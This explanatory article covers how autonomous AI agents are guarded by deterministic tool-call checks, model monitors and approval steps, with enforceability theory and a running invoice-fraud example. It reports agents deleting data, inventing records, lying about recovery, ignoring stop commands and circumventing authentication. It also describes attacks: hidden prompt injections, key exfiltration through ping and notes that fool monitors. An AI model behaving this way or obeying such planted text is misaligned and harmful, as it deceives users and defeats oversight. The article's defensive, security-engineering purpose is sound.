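# Guarding autonomous AI agents: deterministic checks, model monitors and shared failures

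## What guards an AI agent and how it can fail

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps and acts on other computer systems. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes a weblog on AI software, describes agents as large language models "calling tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is any software the model can use, such as a search engine, a mail program, a database or a bank's payment service. The model produces only text, so to act it writes a structured request called a tool call, such as pay(account, amount). A surrounding program, the harness, passes the request to the tool and returns the result to the model, which then writes its next request. The harness need not do more than this. OpenAI points out in its guide for companies, *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), that a harness does not by itself isolate an agent from anything.

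Companies have begun to let AI agents make payments, delete data, publish content and run code, so they need a way to stop wrong actions. A guard is anything that can allow, block or hold what an agent is about to do. It may be a few lines of code, a second AI model, or a person with an approve button. Security engineers, AI laboratories and safety researchers disagree about how reliable each of these is.

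### Why an action matters more than a sentence

An AI agent's error can take full effect before anyone sees it, whereas someone normally reads a chatbot's mistake before it has any consequences. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) recounts three cases. An investor had spent eight days building a prototype with a coding agent from Replit and had written his key restrictions in capital letters. On the ninth day, the agent deleted 1,206 records of executives, made up four thousand users to cover the damage, and falsely told him that the deleted data could not be recovered. At Amazon, a coding tool chose to delete and recreate a cloud environment, and a 13-hour outage followed. A researcher at Meta repeatedly sent stop commands from her phone while an agent deleted her e-mail in bulk, but it continued until she ended the process by hand.

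The investor could find out that the claim about recovery was wrong, but the deletion was an action, and finding out about it did not undo it. Some effects are worse because nobody can reliably reverse them. OpenAI's examples are money transfers, changes to production systems and leaks of protected data. OpenAI also proposes assessing risk by the "maximum completed effect", the most consequential thing an agent can bring about before an independent person or system has to decide again.

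### An invoice with new bank details

OpenAI's guide compares three ways of handling the same invoice. An employee compares it with the purchase order and the supplier's record, notices anything odd, and either pays it or refers it to a superior. Conventional software applies fixed validation rules and stops at anything outside them. An agent reads the invoice and related correspondence, chooses its tools, and adapts when information is missing. Companies want agents for this adaptability, but it also causes problems. In OpenAI's example, the agent discovers that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The company may well permit both the vendor and the amount, but renewing the subscription means entering into a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do.

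Nobody was working against that agent. Now suppose an e-mail arrives with an invoice for 18,400 euros, apparently from a firm that has supplied the company for years. The goods and the price look right. At the bottom is a new account number, with a note that the firm has changed banks. The agent matches the invoice to an order and proposes pay(new account, 18,400). The supplier may really have changed banks, or a thief may have written the e-mail.

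Fraudsters tried this on human bookkeepers long before there were agents. Agents add the risk of prompt injection, in which someone plants an instruction in data that a model reads, and the model may follow it as if its user had given it. The forged e-mail could contain a sentence in white text on a white background, stating that the finance department has already confirmed the new account by telephone. A bookkeeper wouldn't see that sentence, but the model would read it. OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software risks, puts prompt injection at the top of its list for AI applications, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control*.

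### Three places for a guard

A company can guard what the agent reads, what it does, and what it can reach.

A guard on reading screens outside material before it reaches the model. It might strip invisible text out of e-mails, or run each message past a small classifier trained to spot planted instructions. In Help Net Security's *LLM agent security needs more than guardrails*, Madhu Shashanka, chief scientist at the vendor Concentric AI, says such filters lower the rate of bad outcomes but never to zero. He puts more weight on keeping material away from the agent, since an agent cannot leak a file it cannot read. That is sound advice for salary lists, but it does little for the invoice, because reading suppliers' mail is the agent's job.

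A guard on an agent's actions sits at the enforcement point, between the agent and its tools, where every call must pass. A proposed payment reaches the guard as plain data, an account number and an amount, however persuasive the e-mail behind it was. Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, sells a guard of this kind that can inspect a call's individual parameters, as its *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* explains.

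Limits on what an agent can reach apply no matter what it attempts. One such limit is the sandbox, an isolated computing environment with few or no outside connections. In IT Brew's *7 tried-and-true controls for agentic AI*, Aaron Beardslee of the security company Securonix says he lets his agents communicate only with a particular target through particular ports. Permissions are another limit. Help Net Security's *AWS limits AI agents’ data access, even when manipulated* (2026) describes a demonstration in which sales and finance staff share one agent, and each request carries the identity of the employee who made it. The database then withholds finance records from a salesperson no matter how the agent phrases its query. A bank could likewise accept the invoice agent's credentials only for payments to registered payees, or only up to a daily total. A daily total would cap the loss but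 could not distinguish a forged invoice from a genuine one below the cap.

Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, warn against giving any single agent sensitive data, a channel to the outside and exposure to untrusted content all at once. The invoice agent has all three because its job involves seeing the company's accounts, sending money and opening e-mail from strangers. They recommend splitting the work so that no one component has all three. For instance, one program might read the mail and extract the figures, while another, which never sees the mail, makes the payment.

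### A fixed rule and a second model

A deterministic check is code that applies fixed rules and gives the same verdict for the same input and state. The rules come from a policy, the company's written statement of which actions it allows. For the invoice, the rule might allow payment only to the account already in the supplier file. The proposed account is different, so the check holds the payment. The e-mail's wording can't change the verdict because the code never reads the e-mail.

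That verdict is strong because it relies on the supplier file, an evidence source, meaning a record independent of the agent. If the agent can edit the file, the file is no longer independent. A forger then only needs to get the new account number entered in the file first, and the same check, working as intended, will approve the payment.

A model monitor is an AI model that reads an agent's actions, and sometimes its written reasoning, and judges them. A monitor given the e-mail, the invoice and the proposed payment might flag the payment because the sender's address differs from the supplier's by one letter, the sender is pressing for payment today, and the new account is in another country. It can do this without anyone having written a rule for these signs. But the monitor also reads the e-mail, so a sentence that misled the agent may mislead the monitor too. The risk is greater if both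 are of the same class, meaning that they share a base model, a developer, training data or a general method, because they may then share weaknesses.

### Misses and false alarms

A guard can fail by letting a bad action through, which is a miss, or by blocking or flagging a good one, which is a false alarm. The miss rate is the share of bad actions that get past the guard, and the false-alarm rate is the share of good actions that it blocks or flags. Judging a guard requires both rates, because a guard that blocks every action has a miss rate of zero but makes the agent useless.

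When bad actions are rare, even a guard with a low false-alarm rate can swamp its human reviewers with false alarms. In a hypothetical but plausible case, agents propose 10,000 payments a year, ten of them to forged accounts, and the guard has a miss rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. On average it catches nine forgeries and lets one through. It also stops about a hundred honest payments, so about one held payment in twelve is a forgery. A clerk who reviews the held payments will soon expect the next one to be fine and may approve a forgery, so false alarms at one guard can cause misses at the next. AWS describes the same danger when people must approve every action. They approve by reflex, and their company has shifted the liability to reviewers whom it "placed in a position to fail".

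The right balance between false alarms and misses depends on the action. For a payment, a miss may cost 18,400 euros, while a false alarm causes a delay that annoys the supplier. For a coding agent that opens thousands of files a day, mostly without harm, frequent false alarms would do more damage than the occasional miss.

Two guards with the same error rate can differ in how predictable their failures are. The account rule's failures are easy to list in advance. It will stop every honest change of bank, and it will pass every bad invoice that uses the account on file, such as a supplier's second bill for the same delivery. The company can therefore add a phone call to confirm honest changes and a search for duplicate bills. Testers can estimate how often a model monitor errs on a set of examples, but they cannot list in advance the cases in which it will err. AWS's *Agentic security* observes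 that the same prompt can bring a compliant response from an agent once and a policy violation the next time. A monitor is also a language model, so it may be inconsistent in the same way. Its average error rate on test cases is also a poor guide to how it will perform against an attacker who can keep rewording an e-mail until one version gets through.

Predictability also helps attackers. Computer Weekly's *Agentic AI requires rethink of cloud security strategy* reports a discussion in which Neha Rungta, a director of applied science at AWS, asked the audience whether a support agent should be free to grant refunds of up to $100 or $200. An attacker who learns that the limit is $200 can request $199, then do the same the next day. A rule that tracks the running total would stop this, but only if someone anticipated the need for it. Huang sees a general gap, in that guards and approvals mostly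 deal with single operations, while harm often comes from their combined effect. A record of forty-seven approved steps may not show where they were leading.

### Who relies on which guard

Rittenhouse and Johnson make the firmest statement for fixed rules in guidance they wrote with three AWS security specialists for a SANS Institute eBook on cloud security. "The model is never the control," they write. They don't count instructions in a prompt as protection, since an attacker can get round them or the model can fail to follow them. They call default-deny at the tool call the most critical pattern, which means the agent may do only what a rule expressly permits. A policy engine, a program that evaluates requests against written rules, checks each call. Low-impact actions run unattended when confidence is high, but high-impact actions go to a person whatever the confidence score.

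Rittenhouse's summary of the chapter, in AWS's *Agentic security*, says that static detection rules made for human behaviour cannot keep up with agents, and calls for continuous monitoring of how agents behave. *Agentic security* therefore supports software that learns what is normal and raises an alarm, but it does not accept an agent's good behaviour, or an instruction to behave well, as a substitute for a rule. Default-deny works from the first day, while the learned alarms need at least 30 days of data before anyone tunes them. Help Net Security notes that the riskiest agents are already running during that month.

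AWS also treats the ranking as open to change. Its *Four security principles* calls deterministic controls outside the agent the starting point, but says specialised guard agents might eventually replace some of them and make better decisions than people managing many complicated rules. It expects some fixed boundaries to remain for the foreseeable future, because certain consequences are unacceptable however well an agent has behaved. AWS sells both policy engines and behavioural monitoring, so it has a commercial interest in both approaches.

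Willison is more sceptical of AI monitors. According to Cadena 3's *¿La solución para agentes de IA rebeldes?*, he warns that a misbehaving agent may try to fool another AI if it suspects that AI is watching. He prefers to keep detailed logs of what an agent does and process them with ordinary tools. Inc. Russia gives the same account and specifies logs of network activity. He thinks much of what went wrong at OpenAI and Anthropic this year was a lapse in basic security, because neither company watched its agents' network traffic closely enough. AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* describes this as the prevailing reaction among security practitioners, whereas safety researchers saw the incidents largely as a crisis of alignment (whether models pursue the goals people intend).

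Willison's preference works better against an agent that breaks out of a sandbox than against the invoice fraud. Network traffic on the day of the fraud would show a connection to the bank, as on any other day. A log of tool calls with their values would show the new account number, and a simple query could find it, but the log could not prevent the fraud unless someone connected it to a control that blocks the call.

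Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI models and sells a monitor named Watcher, argues in *Apollo x Tailscale* (2026) that once an organisation moves from one experimental agent to hundreds, nobody can review every line of code or every call. The investigators of July's intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had the same problem. They faced about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long, and turned to AI for help, as Hall and Thompson (2026) recount in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*. Apollo Research also claims that monitors can find "unknown unknowns" by scanning against a library of thousands of failure modes. The library lists only known failures, but a model can also recognise a case that resembles an entry without matching it.

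OpenAI likewise stresses that agents act at software speed and in ways their developers may not have anticipated. Default-deny partly addresses unanticipated actions, because it refuses any kind of call that nobody thought of. It does not stop an agent from putting a permitted call to bad use, as happened with the subscription renewal. For that case, OpenAI recommends limiting the agent's authority to the task and adding an independent approval boundary, so it is not advising companies to rely on model monitors alone.

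Inside AI laboratories, AI monitors are now the main oversight of agents, according to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026). Developers often build these monitors from their own internal models. In a September 2026 trial, Apollo attacked an OpenAI monitor for coding agents and found vulnerabilities. The UK's AI Security Institute writes in its *Technical primer* (2026) that the efficacy and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood, and that some of the most useful techniques could degrade as AI develops.

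Many practitioners want both deterministic checks and model monitors. Meghan Hollis, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told IT Brew that she sees value in a "guardian agent", a tool that watches agents using both deterministic and AI-based evaluations. Apollo Research's product already works in a similar way. *Announcing Watcher Live* reports that fixed rules come first and settle 55% of the actions in the company's internal traffic, with read-only actions approved by default. A cheap model screens the rest and errs on the side of escalating, sending about 6% of all actions to a stronger model for the final decision.

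A system that uses both deterministic checks and model monitors still needs to settle which one makes the final decision. In Watcher Live, a model decides wherever no rule applies. If a payment system worked the same way and had no rule about account numbers, the model could release the 18,400 euros if it judged the e-mail genuine. Under the SANS and AWS guidance, the payment would be held for a clerk, even if the supplier really had changed banks.

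## What theory says a guard can enforce

There are some rules that no guard can enforce, whether it is code or a model. Computer scientists worked out many of these limits for ordinary software decades ago, and several papers in 2026 extended the results to AI agents. The limits have different causes and different remedies. For example, a guard that lacks a fact may need a telephone call to get it, and a larger model would not help.

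### Rules that fail at a definite step

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), the computer scientist Fred Schneider considered guards that watch a running program step by step and stop it when its next step would break the policy. Firewalls and most access controls in operating systems work this way. Such a guard can base its decisions on what the program has done so far, but not on what it will do later or would have done with other input.

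Schneider showed that these guards can enforce only safety properties. Informally, a safety property is a rule that some bad thing never happens. More exactly, every run that breaks the rule must contain a point after which nothing can put matters right. If Γ is the set of acceptable runs and σ is a run outside it, there must be a number of steps i such that the first i steps of σ, followed by any continuation τ whatever, also lie outside Γ:

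σ ∉ Γ ⇒ ∃i ∀τ: σ[..i]τ ∉ Γ

This is because the guard has to decide from a finite history. If that history did not show at any step that a run was bad, the guard would have no step at which to stop it.

Schneider's example of an enforceable rule is that a program must not send messages after reading a file. The guard needs one bit of memory, which it sets at the first read. After that, it blocks every send. "Never pay an account that is not in the supplier file" is also a safety property, because any violation would occur at a particular payment call.

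His example of a rule that such a guard cannot enforce is that an online customer who pays must receive the service. Suppose the seller's program has taken the money and delivered nothing. However long this has gone on, the program might still deliver at its next step, so there is no point at which it has definitely broken the rule. A guard can enforce a weaker rule, that after taking payment the program does nothing except deliver. But a program that takes the money and then stops altogether obeys that rule. The invoice agent's employer faces the same difficulty with "pay every genuine invoice eventually", because a guard that can block bad payments still can't make the agent send good ones.

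Adding a deadline to a rule doesn't necessarily make it enforceable, even though a rule such as "deliver within thirty days" fails at a definite moment. Schneider discusses a rule of this kind, under which nobody may go without access to a resource for more than a set number of seconds. The rule is a safety property, but a guard can't enforce it because time keeps passing after the guard stops the program.

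Schneider's result also requires that the guard see every relevant step, be able to stop the program, and have memory that the program cannot alter. It does not cover an agent that can reach the bank by a second route or edit the guard's records.

Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006), later corrected the result. An enforceable rule must be a safety property, but the guard must also be able to compute whether the next step would break it. They separated two reasons for failure that people often confuse. A guard may lack the computing power to decide this from the information it has, in which case a different guard might succeed. Or it may be unable to observe the events that matter, in which case every guard with the same view also fails.

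### When no algorithm can decide

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, examine how computation limits what a guard can enforce. In their model, a policy is a set of forbidden texts. A guard is a program that receives a prompt and the language model's output, and always finishes by either blocking or passing the output. A guard is exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. A policy is decidable if some algorithm, given any text, always finishes and correctly reports whether the policy forbids it. They prove that if the language model can produce every finite text, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable.

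If an algorithm can determine whether any given output is allowed under a policy, a guard can enforce that policy by running the algorithm on each output and blocking the forbidden ones.

Conversely, if an exact guard exists, an algorithm can use it to decide whether the policy forbids any given text. The algorithm runs the model on one combination of prompt and random seed after another until the model produces exactly that text. This search always ends because the model can produce every text. The algorithm then gives the prompt and the text to the guard, whose verdict is correct because an exact guard is right about everything the model can produce. So if no algorithm can decide the policy, no exact guard exists.

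The proof assumes that every text is a possible output. Without this assumption, the search might run forever, and a guard could count as exact while giving nonsensical verdicts on texts the model never produces.

Every guard for an undecidable policy is wrong about infinitely many texts. If it were wrong about only finitely many, adding a list of corrections would turn it into an algorithm that decides the policy. A guard that never lets a forbidden text through must therefore block infinitely many permitted ones. This also applies to a language model used as a guard, because it is a computable procedure too.

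An algorithm can always tell whether an output contains a phrase from a banned list, but none can do the same for the policy "Never output a program that would delete the customer database" if it covers all possible programs. A program might run a long calculation and delete the database only if the calculation ends, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can tell for every program whether it ends.

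Amer and colleagues present their theorem as a consequence of this and other classical results, and they caution against reading too much into it. Real language models have a maximum output length, so they have finitely many possible outputs. An exact guard therefore exists in principle, if only as an enormous table, but for an undecidable policy no general method can construct the right table for every length.

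The theorem also gives no information about how often errors occur. For any fixed pattern of use, the paper shows that some guard blocks every forbidden output and blocks permitted ones as rarely as we like. This guard passes a finite list of permitted texts, which covers nearly all the permitted text the model writes, and blocks everything else. Again, no single algorithm can produce such guards for an undecidable policy, but their existence shows that a guard can have infinitely many possible errors and still rarely make one. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that guards don't work.

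A guard with a low average error rate can still allow large losses when an attacker chooses some of the inputs. If an attacker makes a fraction α of all requests, succeeds with probability σ and causes a loss of at least λ each time, the expected loss per request is at least α·σ·λ. Suppose thieves send one invoice in a thousand, half of their invoices get past the guard, and each of those costs the company 18,400 euros. The company then loses an average of 9.20 euros per invoice received, however rarely the guard errs on legitimate ones.

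No guard can tell from the text of an arbitrary program whether it will ever make a harmful call, but a guard at the enforcement point can wait until the program attempts the call and then refuse it. Amer and colleagues prove that this enforcement is exact, provided that someone has listed the harmful actions and that the guard can observe and stop each one. The difficulty returns when the harm lies in the content a call delivers. Code can compare the account number and amount in a payment call with a list, but an e-mail call carries a body of text, and whether that text complies with the policy may be undecidable.

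### What changes when the program is an AI agent

In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) starts from Schneider's theory and examines four ways AI agents depart from it. Before each tool call takes effect, Ray's guard, which he calls a gate, allows it, blocks it or replaces it with another call.

Some guards in the older theory could enforce rules such as "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" by holding the payment in a buffer until the confirmation arrived. Ray's gate has to decide when the payment call comes in, and an agent's effects may be impossible to undo. If the gate blocks the call, it may have stopped an agent that was about to confirm. If it allows the call and no confirmation follows, the money has gone. Reversing the order makes the rule enforceable, because "no payment before a confirmation" is broken at a definite step. Rules that require approval have this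 form. The original rule would also be enforceable if the bank provided the buffer by keeping transfers pending until the customer confirmed them.

Account numbers and amounts have no fixed limit, so a cap on payments to each recipient needs a separate running total for each. Applying such a rule to one call is easy. It is harder for a company to check its rules in advance, for instance to find out whether they can ever block anything. Ray proves that no algorithm can do this in general if the rules may use two counters that go up and down and can be tested for zero, because two such counters are enough to simulate any computer. The check becomes possible if counters only rise, rules compare each counter only with a fixed limit, and a few further restrictions hold. Daily caps meet these conditions, as does a ban on sending anything after the user has revoked access. The policy language also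 matters when checking a single call. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) uses Datalog, a logic language in which every evaluation ends with an answer.

Some rules contain a term that only a fallible judge can apply. Ray gives the example of a rule that forbids e-mailing personal data to anyone outside an approved list. Code can check the recipient against the list, but a model or a person has to decide whether the message contains personal data. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, implies that for any given information there is a lowest possible false-alarm rate at each miss rate. No committee of judges or wrapper can beat that rate using only the same information.

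More information can lower a judge's minimum error rate, but the judge has to be able to use it. Ray built 123 pairs of identical proposed tool calls that differed only in whether the instruction behind the call came from the user or from untrusted material. A judge that sees only the call can do no better than chance. With the context included, a model with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorised call the higher risk score in 97% of pairs, counting ties as half. The figure was 56% for a model with 3 billion parameters and 50% for one with half a billion.

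Misses also accumulate over a long task. If a judge misses each bad action independently with probability β, the chance that at least one of H bad actions gets through is 1 − (1 − β)^H. At a miss rate of 5%, a judge has about a 40% chance of letting through at least one of ten forged payments. Real misses may not be independent, and an agent may change its behaviour after a block, either giving up or trying a different bad action. Logs recorded without a guard can look identical for an agent that would give up and one that would try again, so Ray concludes that such logs can't establish how well a guard will work once it is in place.

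His reruns support this. He ran 389 tasks with and without a guard based on the 7-billion-parameter model, and 29 attacks succeeded only without the guard while 22 succeeded only with it. The guard based on the 3-billion-parameter model did better, with 34 attacks succeeding only without it and 5 only with it, but it blocked 78% of all calls in the main experiment.

Finally, untrusted text can influence both the actions an agent proposes and how the judge rates them. Ray inserted a 16-token note suggesting that an administrator had already approved the action. The requested action was unchanged, but the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges.

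### Two meanings of "certified"

Ray uses "certified" for two different guarantees, and a company buying a certified guard needs to know which one it is getting.

One kind of guarantee is relative to fixed predicates, which are the yes-or-no facts that a rule relies on, such as "this account is in the supplier file". For every possible sequence of proposed actions, including one chosen by an attacker, the gate never allows a violation of the rule and never interferes with a sequence that complies. The rule must be a safety property that the gate can track from the history of completed actions, and the gate must rule on every call before it takes effect. The proof assumes that a blocked call has no effect in the outside world. It also assumes that the answers to the predicates are always correct, but it doesn't show that the supplier file itself is accurate.

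The other is a statistical bound on risk, for instance that at most 5% of an agent's tasks will include a bad action that the guard let through. To get it, engineers collect examples of bad actions, have the judge score each for risk, and set the blocking threshold low enough that few of the examples would pass. With n examples and a tolerated miss rate τ, they multiply n + 1 by τ, round down to a whole number k, and place the threshold at the k-th lowest score. If k is zero, the guard blocks everything.

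This bound assumes exchangeability, meaning that the bad actions in the sample and those the guard later checks are statistically interchangeable. It also holds only on average over tasks and possible samples, so it does not guarantee anything about a particular payment or about the guard produced by a single calibration.

A guard that blocks everything satisfies the bound, and this happens in practice. Ray tested 23 guards on instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on AI agents, using 97 ordinary instructions and 35 malicious ones. He calibrated the guards on half of the data at a time, so each calibration used only 17 or 18 malicious examples. A 5% target for missed malicious instructions needs at least 19, so all 23 guards blocked everything. With a 10% target, a guard based on Google's Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of the malicious instructions but blocked 78% of the ordinary ones.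 Longer tasks need more examples under the simplest method, which divides the tolerated risk among the steps. For ten steps and a 5% target, each step gets 0.5%, which requires at least 199 examples of bad actions.

An adaptive attacker breaks exchangeability by writing next month's forgeries to differ from last month's in whatever way helps. Ray's corrected bound is δ + H·η, where δ is the original target, H is the number of steps and η is the most an attacker can raise the miss rate at a single step. Engineers can compensate by calibrating to a stricter target, but only if they have verified an upper limit on η that is smaller than δ/H. With one step and a target of 5%, they can't compensate for an attack that adds 20 percentage points to the miss rate. Ray measured the effect of his administrator note at one fixed threshold, so the result doesn't establish how a calibrated guard would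 perform, but it makes it harder to assume that η is small.

### A checkable rule and its purpose

Even the stronger guarantee covers only the rule as written. Schneider already noted this in his example of the file and the message. The rule keeps a program from leaking what it has read only if "send" includes every way of sending, some of which may be deep inside the system.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, describes a case of this with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent needed human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown addresses, but not for ping, which tests whether another computer is reachable. An attacker could hide instructions in a code file that made the agent read secret keys and put them in the address it asked ping to look up. The look-up then sent the keys to the attacker's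 server. Enforcing the approval list more strictly would not have helped, because ping was not on it. The researchers say that verifying whether a policy captures what its writers intended is an open problem.

A guard can also check single actions without ensuring that the whole task is safe. According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of methods for specifying and enforcing agents' behaviour, most existing systems verify the safety of actions, but none reliably does this for whole tasks at scale. The survey describes models that made up user identifiers to get past authentication checks, and that found other unsafe routes after a guard blocked the direct one.

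For the invoice agent, the rule "pay only accounts in the supplier file" meets every condition in the theory. A violation would occur at a specific call, the look-up always finishes, and the guard can refuse the payment, provided that no payment can bypass it.

The company, though, wants to pay only genuine invoices. An invoice is genuine if the supplier really sent it and the company really owes the money, and neither fact is in the e-mail. Suppose a thief takes over the supplier's mailbox and uses it to announce a new bank account. An honest supplier could send the same message from the same address. The guard would have the same e-mail, order and supplier file in both cases, so even with unlimited computing power it would have to treat them alike, and it would be wrong in one of them. Hamlen and colleagues would class this as a failure to observe. Only new evidence can fix it, such as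 a call to a number the company already had.

The decidability theorem treats a policy as a fixed set of texts, so it doesn't cover cases where the same invoice is genuine on one occasion and forged on another. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) gives a formal model that fits these cases better. In this model, whether an action is allowed can depend on the state of the world as well as on the recorded history, and the world can change while the record stays the same. For example, if a supplier closes its account without telling its customers, their records of the account become wrong even though nobody has changed them.

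Many forgeries are cruder than the one from the stolen mailbox, and a model monitor may spot them. But its verdict remains an estimate from the records it sees, so the company still has reason to let the account rule stand in for the question of genuineness. The two can come apart in both directions:

| | Genuine invoice | Invoice that is not genuine |
|---|---|---|
| **Account in the file** | The guard correctly allows payment. | The guard allows payment of a duplicate, an inflated bill or a bill for goods that never came. |
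| **Account not in the file** | The guard holds up an honest change of bank or a new supplier. | The guard correctly stops the forgery. |

The substitution works against the forged e-mail because the thief needs the money to reach an account he controls. The rule prevents this without determining who wrote the message. It does not stop a real supplier from overcharging, since the money still goes to the correct account.

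Schneider points out that a guard enforcing a stricter rule also enforces any looser rule that the stricter one implies, but forbids some acceptable behaviour. A rule stricter than "pay only genuine invoices" would err only by raising false alarms, whereas the account rule also lets the duplicate bill through. The company can bring it closer to such a rule by also requiring a matching order, a warehouse receipt and no earlier payment of the same bill. Guards used in series permit only what all of them permit, so each added guard can remove misses and add false alarms. All of these conditions still concern records, and a dishonest warehouse clerk can sign for goods that never arrived.

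False alarms may also do harm. Amer and colleagues argue that caution alone does not make a restriction harmless. They are discussing withheld information, but the point also applies to withheld payments. A small supplier that changes banks and then goes unpaid for two months because of a false alarm may stop delivering or go out of business.

Somebody must still check whether a supplier has really changed banks, but the account rule moves that check to when a clerk edits the supplier file. This is usually a better time, because suppliers change banks far less often than they send bills, and the clerk can ring them without a payment waiting to go out. The company loses that advantage if it lets the agent update the file from incoming e-mail.

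## How deterministic checks on tool calls work

The rule "pay only accounts in the supplier file" protects a company only if a program applies it to every payment before the money moves. That program can be short. The harder work is giving it facts that the agent can't tamper with and making sure the agent can't reach the bank any other way.

### One payment, step by step

Suppose the agent has read the e-mail with the new bank details and requests pay(new account, 18,400). In *Before the Tool Call*, Uchibeke (2026) describes a way to check such requests that he calls pre-action authorization. He founded APort Technologies, which develops the software for it. The check relies on a hook, which makes the harness call another program and wait for its verdict before running a tool. Claude Code and several other agent products already provide such hooks.

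The checking program first parses the call, turning the model's text into typed values such as an account number, an amount and a currency. Parsing mistakes can defeat every later rule. A German supplier writes eighteen thousand four hundred as "18.400", which an English-language program may read as eighteen point four, well under any limit. The program should therefore reject anything that doesn't fit the expected format. It should also send the bank the values it has checked, not the agent's original text.

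Next, the program checks which agent made the call. Uchibeke gives each agent a signed "passport" that lists the kinds of action it may take and its limits, for example $5,000 per payment. If the passport has expired or doesn't cover payments, the program refuses the call at once. Otherwise it looks up the supplier, the order and any earlier payments. These facts must come from the company's records, not from the agent.

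The program then evaluates the rules and either allows the call, denies it or holds it until a person decides. Uchibeke specifies holding calls, but his reference software does not yet implement it, so companies have to build the approval step themselves. When the program denies a call, it gives the agent a reason, which can help an agent doing honest work find a permitted alternative but can also help a misled agent get around the rules.

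Finally, the program logs the agent, the call, the verdict and the time, and signs the entry. Each entry includes a fingerprint of the one before, so removing an entry leaves a trace. In Uchibeke's measurements, a check on the company's servers took a median of 53 milliseconds, including about 15 to evaluate the rules. His software returns the verdict before it finishes writing the log, so a crash in between could leave a payment without a record.

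### Three rules for the invoice agent

Suppose the payment tool also requires an order number. Three short rules then cover most of what the company wants:

```
default: deny

on pay(account, amount, order):
  1. if account is not supplier_file[order.supplier].account:  ask a clerk
  2. if amount > order.value - already_paid(order):            deny
  3. if amount + paid_today() > 50,000:                        ask a clerk
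  otherwise:                                                   allow
```

If several rules apply, the strictest verdict is used. Rule 1 is the account rule. Rule 2 stops a second bill for an order the company has already paid in full. Rule 3 limits the damage from anything the other two miss.

Rule 1 needs only the call and the supplier file, but rules 2 and 3 are stateful, meaning that their results depend on earlier events. Tracking those events can introduce errors. Suppose the company has paid out 20,000 euros today and two requests for 20,000 arrive at the same time. If the program checks both before recording either, each appears to bring the total to 40,000, but the company ends up paying out 60,000. To prevent this, the program has to check a payment and reserve its amount in a single step.

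A programmer could write these rules in ordinary code, but many companies use a policy engine, which keeps the rules in separate files that an auditor can read. Two well-known engines are Cedar, from AWS, and Open Policy Agent, which is free and common in cloud software. The engine only returns a verdict, and the enforcement point has to act on it. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) classifies Cedar as stateless because it judges each request by itself, so the calling program must supply the day's total along with the payment. AWS's newer Dogwood extends Cedar with rules about earlier calls.

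Uchibeke's software has the same limitation. His sample passport includes a daily cap, but he says that the current version evaluates each call independently, so a series of small transfers could exceed a total limit. He plans to add running totals in the next version.

### When no rule applies

The line "default: deny" makes the check refuse any call that no rule permits. A call should also be refused if the check itself breaks down. Uchibeke's program refuses a call if it can't find the relevant rules or reach the service that evaluates them.

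When a fact is missing, the result depends on the rule's wording. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, distinguish preconditions, which block a call until something is true, from prohibitions, which block it while something is true. If a database fails and returns nothing, the precondition "the account must be in the supplier file" blocks every payment, but the prohibition "the account must not be on the fraud list" lets every payment through. Yu, Kim and Choi therefore prefer preconditions for rules about confirmation and authorization.

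Default deny suits an invoice agent with five tools, but it is much harder to apply to a coding agent, which may need thousands of different commands. The test policy that Sistla and colleagues wrote for coding agents allows anything that no rule forbids.

In a contest run by Uchibeke's company, members of the public tried to talk a banking agent into unauthorised transfers, with a $5,000 prize for beating the hardest level. Under a permissive policy, 588 of 788 attempts succeeded. Under the strictest policy, none of 879 did, even though participants in several sessions convinced the model that a transfer was legitimate. This is good evidence that persuading the model doesn't change whether the rules allow a transfer. However, Uchibeke describes the strictest policy as "zero capabilities, $0 limit", so it would have refused an honest transfer too, and the contest doesn't measure false alarms.

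### Who holds the key to the bank

These rules work only if the agent can't pay without going through the check. An agent that holds the bank's access key and can run code could contact the bank directly, or follow a planted instruction to paste the key into an e-mail. The enforcement point should therefore hold the key and attach it to a request only after approving the payment. If the agent contacts the bank by another route, the bank rejects the request because it has no key.

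Deterministic checks on tool calls serve a requirement that dates from 1972. In a study for the US Air Force that year, James Anderson described a reference monitor, which decides whether a program may use a resource. The system must invoke the monitor on every access, and the monitor must be tamperproof and small enough for people to verify.

Uchibeke's hook meets the first requirement only if the harness calls it every time. He treats this as an assumption, since no analysis of the checking algorithm can prove it. Keeping the bank's key at the enforcement point makes the assumption safer, because a payment that skips the hook fails without the key.

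Tampering is a particular danger with coding agents because their work involves editing files. If an agent can change the settings of its own harness, it may be able to switch the hook off. NemoClaw, Nvidia's security software for the agent framework OpenClaw, protects the configuration files and runs its policy engine as a separate process that the agent can't override.

Uchibeke's rules use only comparisons and list look-ups, and a typical set has three to eight rules. But a reviewer also has to trust the parser, the signature check, the supplier database and the harness, because an error in any of them can produce a wrong verdict. Security engineers use the term "trusted computing base" for all the components a guarantee depends on.

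### Following a value from the e-mail to the bank

The three rules for the invoice agent check whether an account number is correct, while taint tracking tracks where it came from. The system marks values from untrusted sources as tainted, passes the mark on to anything computed from them, and limits what the agent can do with tainted values.

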